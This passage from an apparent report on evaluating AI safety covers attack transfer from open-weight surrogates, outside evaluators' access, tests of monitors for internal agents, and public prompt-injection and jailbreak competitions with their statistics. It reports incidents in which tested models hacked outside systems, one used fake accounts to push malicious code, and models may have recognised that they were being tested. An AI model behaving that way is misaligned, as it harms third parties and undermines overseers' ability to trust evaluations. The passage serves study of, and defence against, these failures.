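| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |
| Direct search on the target | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The last row counts harmful goals, with up to 100 attempts at each, while the other rows count transferred attacks, so they can't be compared exactly. But a tester who had only the attacks from Qwen3-8B would have seen 98% of them fail against gpt-oss-120b and might have called the model safe, even though direct search achieved 90% of the goals.

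A low success rate may also reflect a weak attack. Nie and colleagues used the same surrogates as an earlier image attack, M-Attack, and raised the success rate on the same target, GPT-5.4, from 29.1% to 77.2%.

A simple calculation shows how little a failure can be worth. Suppose that a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the target is vulnerable to a certain kind of attack. If it is, each transferred attack works 2% of the time, and if it isn't, none ever works. After n independent failures, the probability that the target is vulnerable is

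0.98ⁿ / (1 + 0.98ⁿ)

After 40 failures, the probability is still about 31%. If each attack worked 70% of the time on a vulnerable target, four failures would bring it below 1%. But testers rarely know the transfer rate for a closed model, so they can't tell which case applies.

A developer could even make a model resist transferred attacks without making it safe. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that image classifiers share a large part of the space of inputs that fool them, but also found cases where attacks don't transfer. They concluded that defences against transferred attacks may be possible even for models that remain vulnerable to direct ones. The low rates for the Claude models are therefore evidence that attacks copied from gpt-oss-120b work badly on them, but they don't show how well the models would resist a search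 for attacks aimed directly at them.

### Whether open weights expose closed models

If attackers can practise on open models, publishing weights could make closed models less safe too. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a review of fully transparent language models. They accept that defenders can use the same access to find and fix weaknesses, but argue the benefit is limited for now because nobody has a cheap and reliable way to patch a model. Further safety training may fail to remove a weakness or may only hide it better, and retraining from scratch is very expensive.

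Vulnerabilities are much harder to patch in the open model than in the closed one, whose operator can add a filter or ban accounts the same day without changing the weights. Angell and colleagues recommend separate safety classifiers because they expect safeguards trained into a model to remain vulnerable to attacks developed on a well-matched surrogate.

Among defenders, outside testers gain the most from using an open model as a surrogate. A company has its own model's weights and doesn't need a surrogate, but an independent researcher may have no other way to run a long search without losing an account. Attackers can run the same searches, and withholding the next open model wouldn't take away the ones they already have. A new release adds to the danger mainly if it is a better surrogate than earlier models.

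Safer open models may be better surrogates. In the experiments by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b was the hardest of the four models to break, and attacks developed on it worked on 46% to 72% of attempts against the other three. Ball and colleagues saw the same direction of transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. These results give closed-model developers a reason to test against attacks developed on each strong open release. They aren't a good argument for releasing weaker models, which would be easier to misuse directly.

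On present evidence, open weights make closed models somewhat more vulnerable, but the benefit to defenders probably outweighs this when outside testers report what they find and operators act on it. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues shared their full collection of attacks only with the affected companies.

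## Deeper access by agreement

When an attack copied from an open model fails on a closed one, the tester usually can't tell why. A developer can remove much of this doubt by giving selected testers more access than the public gets. It can switch off parts of the system for them, show them internal signals and let them read internal documents, while keeping the weights on its own servers.

### What a developer can grant

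Testers can use a helpful-only model to tell whether a poor result came from refusal or from lack of ability, as OpenAI did in its biology tests of gpt-oss-120b. They need only ordinary queries to use such a model.

Switching off the safety classifiers shows what the model would do with the requests they normally block. In the invented service whose input filter blocked 95% of attacks, the success rate without filters could have been anything from 3% to 98%. If a tester resends 200 of the blocked requests with the filters off and 20 succeed, then about 10% of all the blocked requests would succeed, give or take 4 percentage points. That puts the success rate for all attacks without filters between about 8% and 17%.

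If the developer won't switch the classifiers off, it can still share their scores, so the tester can see how close a blocked request came to passing. The scores also help the developer, because a dangerous request that the classifiers only just blocked reveals a weakness to fix.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, though the public product may show only a summary. A tester who reads the original reasoning might find that the model worked out the right answer and then gave a wrong one. The written reasoning isn't a complete record, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

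Log-probabilities make measurements more precise. Suppose that a model picks the correct option on question i of a multiple-choice test with probability pᵢ. If the tester samples one answer to each of n questions, chance adds this much to the variance of the score:

(1/n²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If pᵢ is 0.9 for half of 200 questions and 0.3 for the other half, the standard deviation is about 2.7 percentage points. Log-probabilities give every pᵢ directly, so this error disappears. A tester without them would need 100 answers per question, or 20,000 queries, to reduce the standard deviation to 0.27 points. The method only works when the answer is short enough to score by its probability.

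Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss, as it did in the unlearning experiments. Comparing training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, shows when a failure appeared, as it did with Tulu3's four stages.

Red-teamers can answer some questions from documents, without querying the model. The system prompt may contain an instruction that explains a refusal, and a list of topics left out of the training data shows what the model is likely to know little about. Even a yes-or-no statement from the developer has some value. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

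Testers need time to use all of this. Charnock and colleagues expect testers with one to three weeks to find mostly obvious vulnerabilities, because they have to rely on existing tools and can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. But if testers get more time, the developer may change the model so much before release that they will have examined the wrong version.

One kind of access can partly make up for a lack of another. Log-probabilities, for instance, give a tester with little time more precise results from fewer queries. But Charnock and colleagues don't think the kinds are interchangeable. They expect backdoors, for example, to be very hard to find with queries even if the tester has the full training data. They may be too pessimistic about the value of that data, since a sample of training conversations helped expose the hidden loyalty that Lamerton and Roger's queries had missed.

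### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these grants into three access levels. They based the levels on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. It doesn't define the term in detail, but it lists three standards that can count as appropriate, and each level matches one of them.

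| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, a helpful-only model, checkpoints, raw reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, topics excluded from training, design and performance of filters, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
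| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to classifiers | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The match is the researchers' interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

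The lowest level, AL1, is more demanding than its description suggests. Charnock and colleagues describe it as "black-box model access and minimal information", but it includes a helpful-only model, filters that testers can turn off and details of how the filters work. A tester with this access could answer most of the questions that can't be answered through a public endpoint. The researchers are also inconsistent about time. They write that AL1 testers have too little time to design their own tests, but the level allows 20 days, which they elsewhere describe as enough for thorough work.

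Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4 came out before the Code did, so only the Sonnet 4.5 evaluations can fairly be judged by it. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had offered more than 20 days, and of no closed model that outside evaluators had tested with white-box access. They thought AL2 was clearly within reach of the leading companies.

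### What outside testers have received

Government testers have had some of the best access to safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic worked with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Charnock and colleagues report that the institutes could test several versions of the safety classifiers and see their scores. The companies also told them how the safeguards fitted together, which weaknesses were already known and what the content policies covered. With that information, testers can concentrate on the weakest layer and skip flaws the developer has already found.

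By early 2026, some outsiders could also test models that the public had never used. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without authorisation. A public endpoint would have been of little use because the risk concerned internal models and the controls around them.

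METR has also tested those controls directly. Its *Updates* list two three-week exercises in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor a company's own AI agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic in March 2026, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did it at OpenAI in October. The testers found several new vulnerabilities in both exercises. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

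A tester can reach different conclusions after reading a private document, even without access to a model. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was as low as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

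Someone who had read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. The developer may have left this material out for security rather than to hide a weakness, since examples of what a monitor misses would be useful to an attacker. But an outsider can't judge this without seeing what the developer removed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, so METR could judge for itself whether the five redactions were reasonable.

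### Who controls the findings

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions during the publication process. Such a right could still affect a review, because a reviewer who expects a veto may soften a criticism without being asked.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic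 can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive details.

METR's assessment the following month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing what was missing.

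Readers have to take such conclusions largely on trust, which matters more because much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards from opaque judgments. In her view, companies don't yet make structured claims that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what a good test would be.

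Her objection is strong for questions about method but weaker for facts that a company can't safely publish, such as a way past its filters, because without a trusted evaluator, realistically nobody outside the company would check them. METR's access did lead to disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

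### Leaks, staff time and goodwill

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Even log-probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. The last layer of a language model turns a list h of d activations into one score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = W · h

where W is a fixed matrix. V is usually much larger than d, so the possible lists of scores occupy only d of the V dimensions available to them. Anyone who collects more than d complete lists can count those dimensions and so learn d, the width of the model. Log-probabilities are the same scores shifted by a constant, so nearly the same method works on them. Charnock and colleagues cite research on such attacks and warn that activations and gradients could reveal more, in some cases even weights.

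An evaluator with confidential access also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it called both near misses and increased its spending on security. Evaluators who work for several competing companies may also unintentionally pass knowledge between them.

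Developers need staff to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visits. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single contact person and standard terms, so that each evaluation doesn't start with a new negotiation. Even then, a small developer may find it hard to provide the staff, while a large one can probably afford them.

The greatest drawback for testers is that they depend on the company. A company that grants access voluntarily can choose its evaluators, narrow their questions or decline to invite them again. One of Anthropic's own conditions is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but evaluators without equity still need the company's permission to do their work.

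### Testing capable models without safeguards

Evaluators usually remove a model's normal safeguards before testing its ability to carry out cyberattacks, because otherwise the test would mostly measure the safeguards. If a capable model then reaches real systems, there is much less to stop it from attacking them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models ran without the released products' cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

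Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organization, to review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no further case as serious.

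During a government test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement might come from better training, or the newer models might have detected that they were being tested. OpenAI also disclosed that, during an evaluation, an agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the break-in.

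The error in Anthropic's four cases was in the network connection, and written instructions were no substitute for a real barrier. The cases do not show that testers should leave the safeguards on. Before each run, testers can try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and they can monitor traffic independently of the model. These precautions apply equally to tests by the developer and by outsiders. METR reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

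### Access without copying the weights

A controlled interface can reduce the risk of leaks. One example is the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe, in which the developer's servers run the tester's procedures. The developer can also limit what the servers return. In a GCG search, for example, the server could calculate the gradients, try the token swaps and return only the final suffix and its loss, not the raw gradients. However, the tester has to trust that the server runs the procedure correctly, and the interface may not support a method that nobody anticipated.

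On-site work is better for examining documents and using unusual methods. Testers use the company's computers, perhaps in a room without wireless connections, and the company logs what they open. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically and permissions that cover only what each person needs. METR's team at Anthropic works roughly this way, although its employee-like access is much broader than one test requires. On-site work makes it harder for other people to repeat the results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in comments reported by EconoTimes that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

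A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. The developer could load the weights into it and the tester could load the test questions, and each would see only the agreed results. Unlike the other arrangements, this protects the tester's secrets too, so the developer couldn't prepare answers to the questions. But Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient for very large computations and easier to operate. Current enclaves, for example, require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

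These methods protect the developer's model from the tester, but they don't automatically stop the model from causing harm outside the test. An evaluation of an agent therefore also needs a network that the agent can't leave.

### Rules that shape access

Companies have long had a say in how deep an outside examination should go. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who cite this claim, call it unsubstantiated.

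A proposed safe harbour would help testers who have no agreement with a company. The developer would promise not to sue or ban people who test its products in good faith and follow rules such as reporting serious flaws privately. This would remove much of the legal risk that the NTIA described and let testers finish a long series of attacks without losing their accounts. Someone would have to decide who qualifies, since an honest tester's traffic can look just like an attacker's. A safe harbour doesn't specify any depth of access, so a protected tester using a public endpoint would still see only what it returns.

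The EU Code is the most specific about what testers should get. Charnock and colleagues point to a provision on monitoring after release, under which outside evaluators need access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to their raw reasoning. For evaluations more generally, the Code covers the system prompt, training data and past test results where these are appropriate to the risk and the method. The 20 business days are its clearest number. It doesn't require access to gradients or activations in every case, and companies can easily dispute what counts as "appropriate". A separate standard for evaluators, AEF-1, calls for access "sufficient" to assess the system characteristics under test, but doesn't specify how deep that access must be.

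The AI Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets it request access through a programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code. Developers that don't provide access risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 is broad enough to allow white-box testing, but the Commission decides how much access to request in each case. The article gives no rights to university groups or private red teams that the Commission hasn't appointed.

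In the United States, companies' commitment to outside audits is voluntary. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The announced commitment does not specify how much access auditors must get, so one company could give its auditor a desk and internal tools while another offered little more than an account and a set of documents.

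## Public competitions against many models

A public competition lets hundreds or thousands of people test models with very little access, unlike the few evaluators who get extensive access under confidential agreements. Entrants can send messages and read replies, usually without knowing which model is answering. Organisers hope that varied ideas and prize money will make up for the limited access.

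Numbers alone can help a lot. Suppose that each entrant has a 1% chance of thinking of an attack that works. If 464 people try independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁴ ≈ 99%

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 50 most active of the 464 entrants in a recent contest accounted for about 88% of the activity. With 50 people, the chance falls to about 40%. Entrants also know many of the same tricks, so they bring fewer independent ideas than their number suggests.

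Competitions still have an advantage over a fixed set of test attacks, which goes out of date. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that real attackers keep adapting to their targets, as entrants do. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran against published defences, each scenario had at least one successful entrant.

Two events in 2023 made public red-teaming competitions popular. At the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas, a group called the AI Village let visitors attack several companies' chatbots for points in short timed sessions. In HackAPrompt, an online contest, entrants advanced through increasingly difficult levels by making a model print a set phrase, which a program could easily check. Later contests have targeted agents with tools, for which success is harder to define.

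### How the organisers set up a contest

A scenario describes the agent's job, its tools, the rules it must follow and what the entrant has to make it do. In one from 2025, the agent acts as a medical clerk with the records of 100 patients, and the entrant has to make it break a rule against showing one patient another's file. The tools are simulated, so no real records leak. In an indirect scenario, the entrant writes only text that the agent will come across, such as the description of a local event.

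Attack success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. Dziemian and colleagues usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those cases also met the second condition, so its published success rate is 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a published rate of 0.5%, and about 24% of its harmful actions met the second condition, so it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant to someone worried about the action itself.

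Hiding the models' names stops entrants from favouring a company or looking up a model's known weaknesses. In the 2026 contest, every entrant saw a different set of random names, and the website selected the first in alphabetical order by default, which helped spread people across the models. But anonymity also withholds information that a real attacker might have. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024), by contrast, listed the defences entrants would face. Knowing the defence helped an automated attacker in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, so anonymous contests probably miss some failures that well-informed attackers would find.

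Organisers need automatic judges to check well over a million attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in the largest contest of 2025, programs checked the agent's actions and panels of three language models voted on its text. Entrants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK's AISI. AISI's American counterpart also became a judge, but Gray Swan (2025), the security company that ran the contest, announced this only four days before the end.

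Some entrants tricked the judges into counting attacks that hadn't made the agent misbehave. In one scenario, entrants had to make an agent write in French against its instructions, and one got it to repeat "week-end", which is also a French word, 100 times. Entrants appeal only when their attacks are judged failures, so appeals can add successes but can't remove false ones. Undetected false positives therefore raise the measured success rates.

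Prizes determine where people spend their time. According to the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a break (a successful attack) scored once per entrant, model and scenario, and speed decided ties. The organisers divided $171,800 as follows:

- $86,000 for the entrants with the most breaks
- $45,000 shared out in proportion to the number of breaks
- $25,800 for the first person to break a model in all of a week's scenarios
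- $10,000 for finding harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused
- $5,000 for people who had never broken a model before

Without the prize for wrongful refusals, an agent that refused everything would look perfectly safe. The rules also banned automated attacks and required entrants to keep their breaks private until 30 days after the contest.

Organisers then have to decide who gets the attacks. In 2025, sponsoring companies received the full dataset. In 2026, participating companies received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and the British and American institutes received everything. The public got 95 attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL and on none of the closed models. This limits misuse, but outside researchers can't check most of the successful attacks.

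### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times in 44 scenarios, which the organisers released in four waves. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed in every scenario. The prize money came to about $2.76 per successful attack, not counting staff and computing costs.

Gray Swan (2025) published the counts for each model shortly afterwards. The table shows eight of the 22 models, and its last column gives the number of attempts per break.

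| Model | Breaks | Attempts | Success rate | Attempts per break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,918 | 118,905 | 1.61% | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% | 41 |
| o3 | 349 | 13,958 | 2.50% | 40 |
| "Arcturus" (name withheld) | 3,468 | 102,442 | 3.39% | 30 |
| o3-mini | 3,073 | 72,599 | 4.23% | 24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3,380 | 57,382 | 5.89% | 17 |
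| Llama 3.3-70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% | 15 |

Across all 22 models, entrants needed about 29 attempts per successful attack. The paper gives a much higher overall success rate, 12.7%, because it counts user sessions rather than the 1.8 million individual attempts, and a session probably included several attempts. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The agents were evidently much worse at resisting instructions planted in their data than at resisting a user who openly asked for something forbidden.

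Someone who already has working attacks needs far fewer attempts. The researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke nearly all of them on most models. These results measure how dangerous the collection is once somebody has it, but they give little indication of how long a newcomer would take to find such attacks.

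Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses. Some attacks could be reused in a new scenario by changing only the goal. One such template succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3-70B.

OpenAI's o3 was added to the competition late, which makes its results hard to interpret. The paper warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3, presumably because entrants had already spent weeks practising on other models. Entrants also had less time to find weaknesses peculiar to o3. The timing may even affect the finding that attacks that worked on o3 transferred especially well, since many of them had probably worked on other models before anyone tried them on o3.

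### The indirect prompt injection competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe a contest that covered only indirect prompt injection. It offered $40,000 in prizes and included 13 models, which worked as general assistants with tools, coding agents or agents that operate a graphical interface. A preliminary wave used four scenarios, which the researchers left out of their main results. Two main waves over two weeks used another 37, and only the second included GPT-5.1.

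Entrants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. Entrants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit, so the 12.8% rate partly measures how well they could recognise a success. The 3.2% rate may be too low, because an attack that worked counted as a failure if the entrant didn't submit it.

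Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2. More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between success rate and score on a difficult science exam was −0.31, which could easily be chance with only 13 models.

The researchers counted repeated submissions of the same text to the same model in the same scenario as one attack. They compared texts by a digital fingerprint that changes with a single character, so lightly edited copies stayed in the data. One entrant contributed 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models, all of them real failures but based on roughly one idea.

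Removing duplicates also hides how reliable each attack was. When the researchers later reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

The organisers switched off written reasoning for most models, to be fair to those that can't reason this way, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5. The published attack success rates for models such as GPT-5 were therefore measured in a setting that many customers wouldn't choose for an agent. Reasoning might have made those models safer. In a later test, 30% of the collected attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. But that is only one model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the contest with reasoning on.

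The later test used 2,679 successful attacks. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Surrogate testing showed a similar pattern, with attacks developed on the most resistant open model transferring best. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could adapt a successful attack on one model for use on another, so the results may overstate how well attacks transfer.

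The researchers describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection, because entrants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers would often have to find out both. But they may also be more skilled than the entrants, as OpenAI's GPT-Red was on scenarios from a public competition, and could then exceed these rates.

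### Reading contest results

The attack success rate per attempt, the share of scenarios broken and the time to the first break can rank models differently. In the 2025 contest, entrants broke every model in all 44 scenarios, so the share of scenarios broken doesn't distinguish Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Llama 3.3-70B, even though attacks on Llama had four times the success rate per attempt. That share was more useful in the 2026 contest, where entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. But it still didn't distinguish Gemini from DeepSeek V3.1, which entrants broke in all 29 scenarios it could attempt, even though attacks on DeepSeek had a lower success rate per attempt.

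Models in the 2025 table rank differently by total breaks than by success rate. "Arcturus" has slightly more breaks than Llama 3.1-405B (3,468 compared with 3,380), so it looks a little less safe by total breaks. It looks much safer by success rate, because entrants made about 45,000 more attempts against it. The rate is the better guide here, but it also depends on what people chose to attack.

An entrant got no further leaderboard points for breaking the same model twice in one scenario, so it made sense to move on to something harder. Suppose that someone breaks 40 scenarios in ten attempts each, then spends 500 attempts on each of the last four and breaks those too. The success rate is

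40/400 = 10% if they stop after the easy scenarios

44/2,400 ≈ 1.8% if they finish them all

The same model looks safer when attackers persist, because each failed attempt lowers the measured success rate. In the 2025 contest, the three models with the lowest success rates each received between 98,000 and 119,000 attempts, while the three with the highest each received between 57,000 and 76,000. The rates may therefore exaggerate the difference between strong and weak models, though correcting for this probably wouldn't reverse it.

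The average success rate also hides how well the best attackers did. More than 96% of attempts in the 2025 contest failed, but five people, working by hand, each broke exactly 924 of the 968 combinations of model and scenario (22 × 44) within a month. Their tie suggests that 924 was the highest score possible in practice. A company that expects skilled and patient attackers should give more weight to these top scores than to the average.

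A single lucky or talented person can produce the first break, and it comes sooner when more people start at once. If breaks happen at random, doubling the number of entrants halves the expected wait. The time to the first break can help a company plan how quickly it would need to respond to an attack, but comparing these times for two models means little unless similar numbers of people attacked both.

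Attempts are also not independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of 1.47% with reasoning and 1.61% without, a difference of 0.15 percentage points before rounding. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.05 points, and reasoning would appear to help. But attempts by one person tend to succeed or fail together, because that person has the same skills and reuses the same ideas. Write m for the number of attempts per person and ρ for the correlation between them. The variance then grows by a factor of

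1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 2,000 entrants averaged about 55 attempts each on each version of the model. Nobody has published ρ, but if it were only 0.05, the factor would be 3.7 and the standard error about 0.10 points. The difference would then be 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The gap of about five points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B would remain statistically significant even after a far larger correction.

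The same problem affects the 2026 results. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for agents with tools, which is much too narrow if a few dozen people made most of the attempts.

The number of successes against each model also rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. This could mean that attackers were far from running out of weaknesses to exploit, or that they were reusing a few good templates across scenarios. On some models, successes per attempt increased after several thousand attempts, which suggests that templates explain part of the trend.

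Attacking every model with equal effort gives a cleaner comparison. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably break each one. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not reliably break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of test lacks the variety of a crowd of attackers, so it complements a competition but can't replace one.

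### Gray Swan's new Arena

Gray Swan runs its contests on a website called the Arena. It counted 631 participants in the first contest, held in September and October 2024. They made 100,000 attempts on 25 models and competed for $40,000 in prizes. By December 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company had held 19 contests with 8.5 million conversations and paid out more than $1 million.

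In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest prize fund so far, $300,000 for IPI Black, a contest on indirect prompt injection. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest, and that new scenarios appeared weekly until 2 November.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the public Arena offers only models with guardrails. Private contests for AI companies sometimes use models without them, and Gray Swan vets the participants in those contests and has them sign nondisclosure agreements. The word "guardrails" is vague here, because the organisers of the earlier injection contest asked companies to turn off the separate filters in front of their models. A model with guardrails may simply be one trained to refuse, so comparing contests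 requires knowing which filters were on.

Fredrikson says fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models. In the 2024 contest, entrants broke some Chinese open models within minutes and usually broke models from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. The star of the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent may involve planting text or images on websites, and setting up the tests takes more technical skill. The Arena's community still has about 15,000 members on the chat service Discord, but Fredrikson thinks it would have shrunk if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people interested. The new site has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and he believes a student without a technical background could still become fairly competent.

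If skilled attackers become scarce, it will be harder to tell whether a falling attack success rate is due to safer models or weaker entrants. Organisers could check by including the same old model in every contest. If attacks on that model also succeed less often, the entrants have probably got worse.

In the latest contest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, breaks per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The highest rate was about 38 times the lowest, compared with 17 times in the injection contest and four times in 2025. The contests used different scenarios, so the trend is uncertain, but it fits Fredrikson's account that companies that invested in robustness have pulled ahead.

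### What sponsorship buys

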